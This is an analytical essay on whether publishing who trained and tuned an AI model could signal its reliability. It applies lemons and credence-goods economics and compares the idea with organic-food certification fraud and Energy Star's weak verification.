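# Whether disclosing who trained and tuned an AI model can work as a quality signal

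## Why buyers cannot judge a model's training, and what makes a label informative

The training provenance of an AI model is the record of who trained and tuned it, from which earlier models and on what data. Buyers usually have trouble telling reliable models from unreliable ones, so some people propose that developers publish this record. Provenance would then work as a quality signal, an observable feature that good products have more often than bad ones, so a buyer who sees it should raise her estimate of the product's quality. Shoppers already use organic seals on food this way, and patients use medical degrees. Economists have studied such signals since about 1970 and have worked out fairly exact conditions under which they help.

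Here, a good model is one reliable enough for the buyer's purpose. People also want training records because of other concerns, such as copyright and foreign influence, but a record can address those concerns without revealing anything about reliability.

### What "who trained it" can mean

The developer of a language model usually begins with pretraining. A program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a large collection of documents. The resulting base model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then tunes it. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and hires human raters to compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Often the developer then fits a separate reward model to the raters' choices and uses its scores to steer further training.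 In mathematics and programming, an automatic reward can replace the raters, since a program can check whether a result is right or whether code passes its tests. A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model to get some of its abilities cheaply. One firm may do all of this itself, or it may download another developer's base model and only tune it.

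So the question "who trained it?" runs several questions together. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, a report from the networking company Cisco and the firm VAIL, distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. Five of them answer some version of the question:

- who publishes the model;
- whose weights it descends from (its lineage);
- what data went into it, from the pretraining text to the raters' preferences;
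- which other models generated training examples, criticized answers or supplied rewards;
- who hosts the finished system and can update it.

The remaining kind is the model's behavior, which people find out by measuring the model and not by tracing its history.

For a single model, the five answers can point to different companies and countries. Nemotron is a family of models from the American chip maker NVIDIA. According to their release documents, 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalog descend from base models in Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, ten from NVIDIA's own base models, and nine from Meta's Llama. NVIDIA also reports that it uses Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, so even a Nemotron model built on NVIDIA's own base model may have been trained on Qwen's output. The company that runs a model can also differ from the one that trained it. A bank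 that runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own servers depends on Alibaba for the weights, but Alibaba gets no continuing access to the bank's system.

Chang and colleagues grant that the publisher's name matters for jurisdiction and accountability, but deny that it establishes technical independence. They cite experiments in which researchers planted a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) in pretrained weights and found that it survived later tuning. They use "model provenance" to mean only the descent of trained weights, including formal distillation. The wider sense, the whole record, suits the question of quality better, because a buyer of medical advice may care more about who rated the answers than about whose base model was used.

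### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before paying, but they have to use an experience good, such as wine, to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. Repair work is a typical case, because a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part.

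An AI model has search, experience and credence qualities. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) notes that users can usually observe the price, rough speed and interface, which are search qualities or close to it. The tone of a model's prose, or how well it fits a team's way of working, becomes clear after a week or so of use. Reliability often remains unclear even then. The paper's examples are a fluent answer with invented citations, a program that fails only in edge cases, and a legal or medical recommendation that persuades a nonexpert although it is wrong. The user may discover the mistake only after acting on it, or never. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people struggle to verify the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after use, and that explanations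 can make this harder.

How much of a model's quality is a credence quality depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician, or a member of a physician's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. The same should be broadly true of AI. A hospital with two thousand old cases and known outcomes can test a model on them before signing a contract, which makes much of the model's reliability a search quality for that hospital. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash at home has no such test. She would gain most from a trustworthy signal but is the buyer least able to interpret a training record.

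In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish two strands of research that use the term "credence good" differently. In one, the buyer does not know what she needs but does observe how well she fares with what she gets, as with the car. In the other, she knows what she wants but cannot observe whether she got it. Their examples of the second kind are organic food, tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods, and low-emission electricity. A model's reliability has something of both kinds. Its training provenance is of the second kind, since chatting with a model does not reveal who rated its answers. The proposal therefore offers buyers provenance as evidence of reliability when they can observe neither, so somebody has to vouch for the provenance before it can count as evidence.

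### Lemons, and two rules against them

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the used-car market to examine what happens when only sellers know the quality of what they sell ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for that year's economics prize, includes a version with just two qualities, which can be illustrated with invented figures for AI models. Suppose 30% of models are good. A good model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its developer 70 to supply, while a bad one is worth 40 and costs 20. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. At that price, developers of good models lose money and withdraw. Buyers realize this, and the price drops to 40 or less. Nobody supplies good models, even though each would be worth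 30 more to a buyer than it costs to supply.

In Akerlof's own example, the market disappears. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer would value the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars with quality below p. Those cars have average quality p/2, which is worth only ¾p to a buyer, so she will not pay p. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but the average quality is still only 1, which is worth 1.5 to a buyer.

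One reason the market for AI models has not vanished may be that the gap in knowledge between sellers and buyers is smaller than in Akerlof's used-car example. The owner of a used car has driven it for years. A developer has test results, but it may know no better than a law office how often its model makes mistakes in that office's work. Developers also choose how reliable to make their models, while Akerlof's owners are stuck with the cars they have. The problem is still largely the same, because developers have little reason to spend money on reliability if buyers won't pay more for it.

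Akerlof named some institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brands work partly because customers can stop buying when quality is poor, but this requires them to notice that it is poor. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) observe that warranties are uncommon for professional services, where customers find quality hard to gauge even afterwards. They add that licensing looks at inputs, such as training or staffing, instead of outputs. A provenance label also describes inputs, and in that respect it is closer to a doctor's license than to a guarantee.

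Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three problems that can arise when an expert seller deals with an uninformed buyer: undertreatment (providing the cheap remedy when the buyer needs the expensive one), overtreatment (providing the expensive remedy when the cheap one would do) and overcharging (providing the cheap remedy at the expensive one's price). Each has a rough AI counterpart. A provider might route a hard question to a small model, run a large, costly model on a trivial question, or bill for the large model while the small one answers.

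Dulleck and Kerschbamer analyze two rules that restrain the seller. Under liability, the seller may not supply the cheap remedy when the buyer needs the expensive one. Under verifiability, the buyer can prove which remedy she received, so the seller may not charge for the expensive one after supplying the cheap one. They show that either rule is enough for efficient and honest treatment if customers are alike and each is committed to accepting the treatment once the seller has made the diagnosis. Verifiability alone works through prices. A seller who earns the same margin on both remedies has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Buyers can see this from the posted prices, so sellers do best by posting prices with equal margins.

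Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory with 936 students, who played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. The cheap remedy cost the seller 2, the expensive one cost 6, and a solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. In the simplest version of the market, without competition or reputation, buyers traded about half the time when sellers bore no liability and more than 80% when they did. Liability raised efficiency, the share of possible gains that the market realized, from under 20% to over 80%. Verifiability alone had almost no benefit. Sellers undertreated 60% of the time with it and 53% with neither rule, and they rarely posted the equal-margin prices that the theory depends on. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran similar markets with people and with language models. Among people, liability again raised efficiency and verifiability did not. When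 language models played both buyers and sellers, no transaction succeeded without liability.

This is a mild warning about provenance. With a true training record, as with verifiability, the buyer learns what went into the product but not whether it was what she needed. The parallel is loose, though. Verifiability failed in the laboratory because of how sellers set two prices, while a training record is supposed to help by letting buyers choose among sellers.

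### Signals, disclosure and certification

Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling explains how a seller can convince buyers by doing something costly. His example was education. Suppose that schooling adds nothing to a worker's output, but that able workers get through it with less effort. Employers who believe graduates are more able may then pay them more. Only able workers will find a degree worth the effort, so the employers' belief will be correct. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the fundamental insight is that the cost has to differ sufficiently between good and bad senders. Suppose a label raises the price of a model by 30. If getting the label costs a good developer 10 and a bad one 40, only the good developer will get it. If it costs both 10, both will get it.

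Licensed data and specialist raters are expensive, but the expense alone doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A careless developer can hire the same physicians at the same hourly rate and then make poor use of what they write. To be a costly signal in Spence's sense, the spending would have to be more costly for the careless developer.

Disclosure is simpler than signaling. It is a seller's own statement of facts about its product, voluntary or required by law, and the seller need not give up anything but a secret to make it. Certification is a statement by someone other than the seller that the product meets a standard. American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical devices for a fee, and Dranove and Jin describe how this let the better manufacturers set themselves apart. Sellers still often pay for their own certificates, which gives a certifier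 some reason to be lenient.

Cutting across that division is another, between a process label, which concerns how someone made a thing, and a performance label, which reports how the thing did when someone measured it. "Organic" is a process label and a car's fuel economy figure is a performance label. For a model, "tuned on ratings from licensed physicians" is the former, and "answered 91% of the questions on such-and-such a test correctly" the latter. A buyer who wants reliability would seem better off with the performance label. But the failures she fears may be too rare to show up on a test, and a developer can train a model towards a known test. A process label avoids those troubles at the price of an additional assumption, that the process in question does tend to produce reliable models. Somebody must have established this by measuring performance at some point. (A buyer who objects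 to unlicensed training data for its own sake needs no such assumption.)

### How much a label should change an estimate

A label of any type informs a buyer only to the extent that good models carry it more often than bad ones. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 models are good, and 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones carry a certain label. Then 240 good models and 280 bad ones carry it, so a labelled model has a 46% chance (240/520) of being good. That is higher than the 30% chance the buyer started with, but the labelled model is still more likely to be bad than good.

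If the developers of bad models adopt the label until 80% of those models carry it, 240 good and 560 bad models will have the label. The probability that a labeled model is good then falls back to 240/800, the same 30% the buyer started with. The label is then worthless as a signal, even though every developer using it may really have licensed the data or hired the physicians.

| Share of bad models with the label | Chance that a labelled model is good | Chance that an unlabelled model is good |
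|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

How informative a label is depends on the ratio between the share of good models that carry it and the share of bad models that do. Suppose 30% of models are good. If 80% of good models and 40% of bad ones carry the label, seeing it doubles the odds that a model is good, from 3:7 to 6:7. If 80% of both groups carry it, the odds don't change. A buyer therefore can't tell how informative a label is by looking only at the products that carry it. She needs to know how common it is among bad products, and their sellers are reluctant to disclose that.

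An informative label may still not raise the price enough to keep good models on the market. In the lemons example, a buyer would pay up to 100 for a good model and 40 for a bad one, and a good model cost 70 to supply. If a labelled model has a 46% chance of being good, it is worth 40 + 0.46 × 60, or about 68, to a buyer. That is more than the 58 it would be worth without the label, but developers of good models still cannot cover their costs, so they leave. They stay only if the chance reaches 50%, which requires that no more than about 34% of bad models carry the label. If only 10% do, a labelled model is worth about 86, well above the cost of supplying a good one.

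### What buyers can infer from silence

So far someone has had to decide which labels exist and who gets them. According to a well-known argument, this is unnecessary because sellers will reveal their quality unprompted. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose that models come in three equally common qualities, worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer, and that at first no developer discloses its model's quality. Buyers pay the average, 60. A developer with a 90 model can earn more by proving its model's quality, so it discloses and charges 90. Buyers now know that an undisclosed model is worth either 60 or 30, so they pay 45 for one. Developers with 60 models then gain by disclosing too. Buyers infer that any model still undisclosed is worth 30, so the remaining developers get 30 whether or not they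 disclose. All developers except those with the worst models have now disclosed, without any law requiring it.

If this happened in practice, voluntary publication of training records would be enough, and buyers could safely assume the worst of any developer that published nothing. But that conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the same three models show what happens when each one fails.

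This process requires disclosure to be free. If disclosure costs 20, the developer of the model worth 90 still discloses and keeps 70. The developer of the model worth 60 would keep only 40, less than the 45 it gets by not disclosing, so the process stops after one step. For a training record, the main cost is probably commercial, because rivals can read it too.

Buyers must also be able to verify what a developer discloses. Otherwise the developer whose model has a quality of 30 will claim 90, as will every other developer, and buyers will learn nothing from the claims. This is a serious problem for provenance because buyers cannot observe it, though researchers have begun to test claims about lineage by comparing models' weights and outputs.

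Sellers also have to know their own quality, and buyers have to know that they do. Suppose that half of the developers at each quality level have never measured their models properly and so have nothing to disclose. Developers who know their models are worth 30 can then stay silent too, because buyers can't tell them apart from those who don't know. The average silent model is worth 52.50, well above 30. A firm that tunes a downloaded base model may similarly not know the quality of the data used to train that base model.

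Finally, buyers have to notice when a developer leaves information out and infer that it is unfavorable. Buyers who don't will keep paying 60 for a model worth 30.

The unravelling argument also requires buyers to agree on which answers are bad, a condition that gets less attention because it holds so naturally for quality. All buyers prefer a test score of 90 to one of 30, but they may disagree about whether descent from Qwen or from Llama is better, or whether human raters are preferable to automatic rewards. Where they disagree, there is no single worst answer for them to infer from silence, and a developer that says nothing about lineage may only be trying to avoid putting off some of its customers. The argument should therefore apply better to test results than to most of a training record.

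Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence and concluded that unravelling often does not occur in practice. Erlei and colleagues write that sellers instead disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or add complexity until the important attributes are hard to find. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has documented that AI developers leave much about their training unpublished.

A legal disclosure requirement would address silence and certification would address false claims, but neither ensures that buyers understand what they read. Zhang and colleagues analyze this problem in a theoretical market with two competing AI providers. The more reliable model saves each user errors worth v, but it is slower, which reduces its value to each user by ℓ. Its provider can buy a certificate that is always truthful, but only a share λ of users can interpret it. Everyone notices the slowness, so on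 average users perceive the better model's advantage as λv − ℓ. If v is 10 and ℓ is 3, more than 30% of users must understand the certificate before the better model can win most customers at equal prices. If only 20% understand it, users on average perceive the better model as worse than its rival by 1, although its true advantage is 7.

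## Organic food labels

Organic certification is the closest established parallel to a provenance label for AI models, because it certifies a process that the buyer cannot see in the product. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) notes in *Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a rule that tightened the checks on farms and traders, that even businesses buying organic products for resale cannot easily verify that they are organic. Americans still bought more than $63 billion worth of organic products in 2021.

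### From the standard to the seal

Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990, and the national standard took effect in October 2002. Organic farmers may not plant genetically modified crops or use synthetic fertilizers or pesticides, except for a limited number of approved chemicals. Animals sold as organic must eat organic feed.

USDA writes the organic standard and accredits the certifiers that do most of the inspecting. Carter, in *How the United States Regulates Organic Foods Effectively*, counts 48 certifiers based in the United States: 20 government bodies, 11 nonprofits and 17 for-profit businesses. The farm chooses its certifier and pays the fees.

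USDA's *The Organic Certification Process* (2024) describes how a farm becomes certified. The farm applies with an organic system plan, which describes the practices and substances it will use. USDA also has certifiers ask for a history of everything applied to the land in the previous three years. The farm puts the plan into practice while the certifier reviews it, and an inspector then visits to check whether the farm's practices match the plan. The certifier reads the inspector's report and decides whether to certify the farm. To stay certified, the farm updates its plan and has an inspection every year, and it must keep its records for five years, according to NC State Extension's *General Requirements for Certification*.

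Certification consists almost entirely of checking documents and inspecting the farm once a year, with laboratory tests playing a smaller part. According to the Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobbying group, certifiers have had to take samples from at least 5% of their operations each year since 2013. If they chose farms at random at that minimum rate, each farm would be tested about once every twenty years on average. When a test detects a prohibited residue, the U.S. Code requires an investigation, and the authorities may make the producer prove that it did not apply the substance. Residues can also arrive by accident. USDA's *Organic Insider*, an enforcement bulletin, describes organic raspberries from Mexico that tested positive because the grower had sprayed onions with the same equipment and had not cleaned it properly before using it on organic fields.

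### What the seal predicts

The most useful evidence comes from direct comparisons of organic and conventional food. *Are Organic Foods Safer or Healthier Than Conventional Alternatives?* (Smith-Spangler, Brandeau and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 223 studies of food and 17 of people who ate it. Its pooled contamination rates show that the seal's value depends heavily on what the buyer wants to know.

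| Contaminant | Organic samples | Conventional samples |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable pesticide residue on produce | 7% | 38% |
| *E. coli* on produce | 7% | 6% |
| *Campylobacter* on chicken | 67% | 64% |
| *Salmonella* on chicken | 35% | 34% |

The organic seal is a strong signal of lower pesticide residues. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the nine studies used different detection limits and one large American data set oversampled suppliers with past violations, but the gap between organic and conventional food is wide. The seal is almost useless as a signal of bacterial contamination. It is a better signal of antibiotic resistance, since the risk of finding bacteria resistant to three or more antibiotics was 33 percentage points higher in conventional chicken and pork than in organic. Organic rules restrict pesticides and the routine use of antibiotics, so the seal best predicts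 the traits that the rules affect most directly.

Organic rules affect nutrients less directly, and the evidence for a difference in nutrients is weaker. Smith-Spangler and colleagues found no significant differences in vitamins. Of eleven other nutrients in produce, only phosphorus and total phenols (a group of plant compounds that includes many antioxidants) were significantly higher in organic samples. The phosphorus difference had no clinical importance, and the phenol difference was no longer significant when they excluded studies that had not reported their sample sizes. Studies that found no difference also tended to report too little detail to be pooled, which would bias the average in favor of organic food.

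Two years later, a review by Marcin Barański and colleagues in the *British Journal of Nutrition* pooled 343 publications and reached a much more favorable conclusion. It estimated that organic crops had higher concentrations of several groups of antioxidants, from 19% more phenolic acids to 69% more flavanones, and less of the toxic metal cadmium. Both reviews found fewer pesticide residues and more phenols in organic crops, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly over how far to trust the phenol result. Neither review showed that the extra phenols make anyone healthier. Only three of the human studies in the 2012 review looked at clinical outcomes, and these found no significant overall difference in allergies or *Campylobacter* illness.

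Shoppers can also draw conclusions from an organic seal that its certifiers have not endorsed. In 2010, the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz asked people about Oreo cookies, describing them to some participants as made with organic flour and sugar. Participants judged the organic cookies to be lower in calories and suitable for eating more often, although the nutrition label gave the same calorie count for both. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to excuse a dieter from exercising if the dieter had just chosen an organic dessert instead of a conventional one. These were answers to a questionnaire, and people may be more careful with their own diets. But the correct calorie count did not prevent the error in the first experiment, so printing a test score beside an AI model's training record may not stop buyers from reading too much into the record.

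### What the premium pays for

The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) puts the retail markup for organic food at as little as 5 or 6% for produce and at well over 100% for beef. Organic grain can cost two or three times as much as conventional grain, according to the journalist Bart Pfankuch. Many buyers also care about the environment and animal welfare, so these premiums don't just measure how much better they think the food is. A shopper who objects to synthetic pesticides on principle gets what she paid for even if the apple is no more nutritious. A hospital buying a diagnostic model gets no comparable benefit from physician-rated training if it fails to make the model more accurate.

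The premium also attracts fraud. Spence's signals cost bad senders more than good ones, but organic certification costs honest grain farmers more than dishonest ones. An honest farmer pays for extra labor and does without convenient pesticides, while a dishonest one pays little beyond the certifier's fee. The seal is expensive for the dishonest farmer only if he gets caught, and for many years that was unlikely.

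### How Randy Constant sold ordinary grain as organic

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain broker in Chillicothe, Missouri, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2018 and received a prison sentence of more than ten years. According to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, he sold at least $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, more than 11.5 million bushels, and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. In 2016 alone, his sales equaled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. A *Kansas City Star* investigation, which the Salina Post published as *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), estimated that the grain was worth about half what he charged and traced the scheme back to 2006 or 2007.

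Constant had real organic certificates for fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and he told customers that conventional crops he had bought from other growers came from those fields. He also mixed organic grain with conventional grain. Some of the certified land was no longer organic because it had received prohibited chemicals. *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme* (2020), from the U.S. Attorney's Office in western Missouri, describes how he also sought certification for new land. An associate with no connection to the land attested on a land-history form that certain parcels had received no chemicals for three years, and Constant signed the same form as the applicant.

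His certifier, Quality Assurance International, approved the operation for more than a decade. It later blamed his "highly-organized and sophisticated enterprise", but neither its parent company nor the government would explain what made the enterprise sophisticated. Some of the weaknesses he exploited were ordinary. The Counter reports that inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice. Pesticide residues wash away, so inspectors can find them only by sampling at the right time. In 2010, USDA's inspector general reviewed four certifiers with about 5,000 operations between them and found that none tested for residues.

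A deeper weakness was that each document could look right even though Constant sold more grain than he had organic acres to grow. An inspector who visits a farm and compares it with its plan may never see this, because the excess grain can pass through a different set of books. A competitor noticed that Constant was selling large amounts of grain at prices too low for organic crops, and his tip started the federal investigation.

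An earlier warning came in 2007, when a California processor had a laboratory test a railcar of soybeans from Constant's brokerage. One sample came back as high as 20% genetically modified, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. The brokerage denied fault. The processor's certifier complained to USDA, but nothing came of it. The *Star* concluded that Constant had learned never to pass off genetically modified grain as organic again. From then on he sold conventional grain that was not genetically modified as organic, so the test had pushed him towards a fraud that no equally dependable test could detect.

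Most of the grain went to feed chickens and cattle. The farmers who bought it sold their meat, eggs and other products as organic, and shoppers paid a premium for them. A livestock farmer could follow every rule on his own property and still put a false label on his product.

### The 2024 enforcement rule

The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which USDA began to implement on March 19, 2024, requires certifiers to carry out a mass-balance audit at the annual inspection. The audit compares how much organic product an operation grew or bought with how much it sold, to catch impossible totals. Certifiers must also trace products back to the previous certified operation in the supply chain and inspect at least 5% of operations without notice. USDA argues that better tracing would have helped to expose Constant sooner. That is plausible for the grain he bought from others, but less so for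 grain from certified fields that had been sprayed, since those fields produce no suspicious surplus.

The rule also covers more of the companies between farm and shop. Organic corn on its way to an egg farm might previously have passed through an uncertified trader, broker and warehouse. Most such businesses now need certification, though some are exempt. Every organic import also needs an electronic certificate recording its origin and quantity.

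The Organic Trade Association reported that certifiers approved 1,421 American handling operations between January 1 and mid-June 2024, about three times as many as in the same period of 2023. Certifiers also raised their fees to pay for the additional work, according to *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* in The Organic & Non-GMO Report.

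It is harder to tell how much fraud the rule has prevented. Officials have used irregularities in the import data to find two importers that had brought in goods from China without the required certificates and sold them as organic. From January to June 2026, officials blocked more than 417 metric tons of imports worth over $8.3 million, according to The Gilmer Mirror's reprint of *Organic Insider* (2026). By comparison, investigators in 2017 identified three fraudulent shipments of corn and soybeans that each weighed at least 16,000 metric tons, so the six-month total in 2026 was less than 3% of one such shipment. The rule may have deterred large-scale fraud, or inspectors may be missing it. Seizures alone cannot show which, and random testing of goods already on sale would be more informative.

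Roseboro (2024) quotes the head of USDA's organic program as believing that "up to 95%" of import certificates were valid, but also quotes a grain supplier who was skeptical that the fraud was stopping. Even a valid certificate can accompany conventional grain, as Constant's customers discovered.

Better evidence that checking totals works predates the rule. In 2018 and 2019, USDA compared expected with actual yields on farms around the Black Sea, researched their supply chains and investigated suspicious shipments. At least 180 operations there, 60% of the total, lost their certification, so the region had probably not been growing all the organic grain it sold. Its share of the value of American organic grain and oilseed imports fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018, though the campaign had only just begun by then and may not explain the whole drop.

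### Strict and lenient certifiers

Certifiers apply the same standard, but apparently not equally strictly. A European comparison in ORC Bulletin (2011) found that inspectors imposed severe sanctions on only 0 to 4% of farms in every country covered, while the share with weak sanctions varied considerably between certifiers. The bulletin attributes this variation mostly to how certifiers worked rather than how often farmers broke the rules. *Organic controls in Germany*, which used statistical models to separate farms' risk factors from their certifiers' influence, also concluded that controls needed to be more uniform.

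Farms have a motive to seek out lenient certifiers, since stricter ones grant the same seal. The clearest evidence on whether producers do this comes from a food-safety standard, not organic farming. Bar and Zheng (2019) studied manufacturers that needed audits under the British Retail Consortium's program. They measured a certifier's apparent leniency by its share of high grades in the preceding months, and found that manufacturers were more likely to choose certifiers with a larger share. Some of those certifiers may have given more high grades because they had better clients. Manufacturers also favored certifiers that were nearby or had audited them the year before, so leniency was only one consideration. But the result fits the worry in Zorn, Lippert and Dabbert (2012), *Supervising a system of approved private control bodies for certification*, that without supervision, private certification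 of organic food will suffer from adverse selection, with careless certifiers driving out careful ones.

Replacing private certifiers with public ones would not be enough to prevent fraud. Mark Haines of Sigourney, Iowa, sold over $6.5 million worth of grain as organic even though he had broken organic rules, including by planting treated seed. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he concealed the violations from his certifier, the state agriculture department.

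### What carries over to training records

Firms that tune a downloaded base model are in a similar position to the livestock farmers who bought Constant's grain. Such a firm can describe its own work honestly and still publish a false record, because it has to take the base developer's word for everything done before the download. If the base developer hid its use of another model's outputs, every firm that builds on its weights will repeat the omission in good faith.

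Mass-balance audits would only partly work for AI training data. If a developer claims to have tuned a model on 50,000 ratings from physicians, at five minutes each, an auditor can look for payments for over 4,000 hours of work. This would catch a developer that exaggerated how much work it had paid for, but not one that left out some of the data it used. An acre yields a limited amount of grain, so grain from elsewhere shows up as a surplus. Undisclosed training data creates no such surplus, because a developer's accounts for a licensed library will still balance if it also trains on a pirated one.

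Laboratory tests also have only a partial equivalent for AI models. Researchers can test whether one model descends from another, much like testing soybeans for genetic modification. It is hard to see how a model's weights would reveal whether a physician or a student had rated its answers. Constant's switch to grain that was not genetically modified suggests that if buyers could check only lineage, dishonest developers might report it truthfully and lie about the rest.

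The organic standard also has the advantage of defining the process exactly. An inspector knows which substances are forbidden and for how many years the land must have been free of them. "Tuned by physicians" has no such definition. It could refer to forty ratings by a retired dermatologist or to a million by specialists in every field, and a certifier could truthfully approve both. Somebody would have to set the minimum number of ratings and the qualifications of the raters, then revise them as training methods changed. The organic standard took effect twelve years after Congress passed the underlying act, and farming methods change more slowly than training methods.

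## Energy labels and efficiency certificates

The organic seal is a process label because no laboratory test of an apple can reveal everything the grower did. A refrigerator's efficiency is easier to establish. A technician can run the refrigerator under fixed conditions and measure its electricity use without knowing who built the compressor. Buyers can't easily do this at home, since their electricity bills cover everything in the house. Energy labels are performance labels that give buyers the laboratory's result. They avoid some of the problems of organic certification but have several others.

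### How an appliance earns its label

Energy Star is a voluntary American label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1992 for computers and monitors and later extended to dozens of product types, from boilers to windows. A product either has the label or does not. The manufacturer signs an agreement with EPA and has the product tested by the method set for its category. An independent certification body then decides from the results whether the product meets the requirements. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Certification* reports more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 recognized laboratories. Manufacturers own some of these laboratories. According to EPA's *Laboratory Resources*, a laboratory without accreditation can qualify through a program in which a certification body witnesses or supervises manufacturers' testing.

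The European Union's label is compulsory for the products it covers and grades them from A to G. For a refrigerator, the manufacturer measures annual electricity use by a standard method and divides it by a reference figure for an appliance of that type and size. On the current scale, a result of 41% or less earns an A, and one above 125% gets a G. For most appliances, manufacturers declare the grade themselves, and national authorities test samples of products on sale. In the terms used so far, the European grade is a disclosure required by law. Energy Star is a certification, though until 2011 it was mostly a disclosure too.

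### The covert test of 2010

Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried to get the Energy Star label for products that did not exist. They invented four manufacturing firms, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010). All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the certification logos before they had any approved products.

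The firms then submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two, and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved a gas-powered alarm clock. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system processed the form and the energy figures looked plausible. An approved room air cleaner appeared on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

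Officials also did little to check implausible figures. GAO claimed that its dehumidifier, heat pump and air cleaner were each at least 20% more efficient than any similar product on Energy Star's list. Officials asked only about the dehumidifier, and accepted an e-mail confirming the number.

The process failed mainly because nobody checked most of the manufacturers' data. Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they asked the designated outside body and learned that it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner was supposed to have a safety file number from an outside laboratory, but officials accepted the firm's assurance that it met the standard. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that got no answer. For the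 other 16 products, the main deterrent was a warning on some of the forms that false statements were a crime, and the warning cited the wrong title of the U.S. Code.

As with organic grain, the label cost honest sellers more than dishonest ones, who only had to fill in a form. It still attracted customers. Real companies contacted two of the fake firms to buy from them, and one wanted to place large recurring orders for a power adapter.

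GAO showed that fraud was easy, but it did not measure how common fraud was or test the checks on products already in shops. EPA replied that 98% of the products tested in a 2009 review had met the requirements, according to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*. Both findings can be true, because most appliances come from established firms, and their rivals sometimes test them and report violations. After competitors complained about some LG refrigerators, the Department of Energy (DOE) reached an agreement with LG on how to test them, and later ordered it to remove the label from some models. A buyer in 2009 could probably trust the label on an ordinary refrigerator, but mostly because the sellers were established firms.

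### What third-party testing changed

In 2011, EPA began to require a recognized body to certify products using data from a recognized laboratory (DOE, 2013). To get its fictitious alarm clock certified now, GAO would need a laboratory to report made-up measurements and a certifier to accept them.

Certifiers also retest products after they go on sale. They choose which models to test; EPA may nominate up to half, and the rest are picked at random. According to EPA, the retest normally has to take place in a third-party laboratory in North America, so a manufacturer that ran the first test in its own laboratory cannot run the second there. The manufacturer can dispute a failure before losing the label. *ENERGY STAR® Testing and Verification* gives the early target as at least 10% of certified basic models. By 2024, the minimum was 5% for computers, televisions and several other categories,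 according to EPA's *Verification Testing Responsibilities by Product Category 2024*.

EPA's *ENERGY STAR® Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certifiers tested 1,218 models in 2023 and that 94% complied. EPA disqualified 74 models that year, some of which may have failed in an earlier round. Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74, although only 132 of the models tested were lamps, light fittings or decorative lights. In response, EPA has increased its oversight of companies whose bulbs come from manufacturers with high failure rates. EPA does not nominate models for testing at random and may favor those it suspects, so the 94% is not a reliable estimate for all labelled products, and the fall from 98% in 2009 does not show that compliance got worse.

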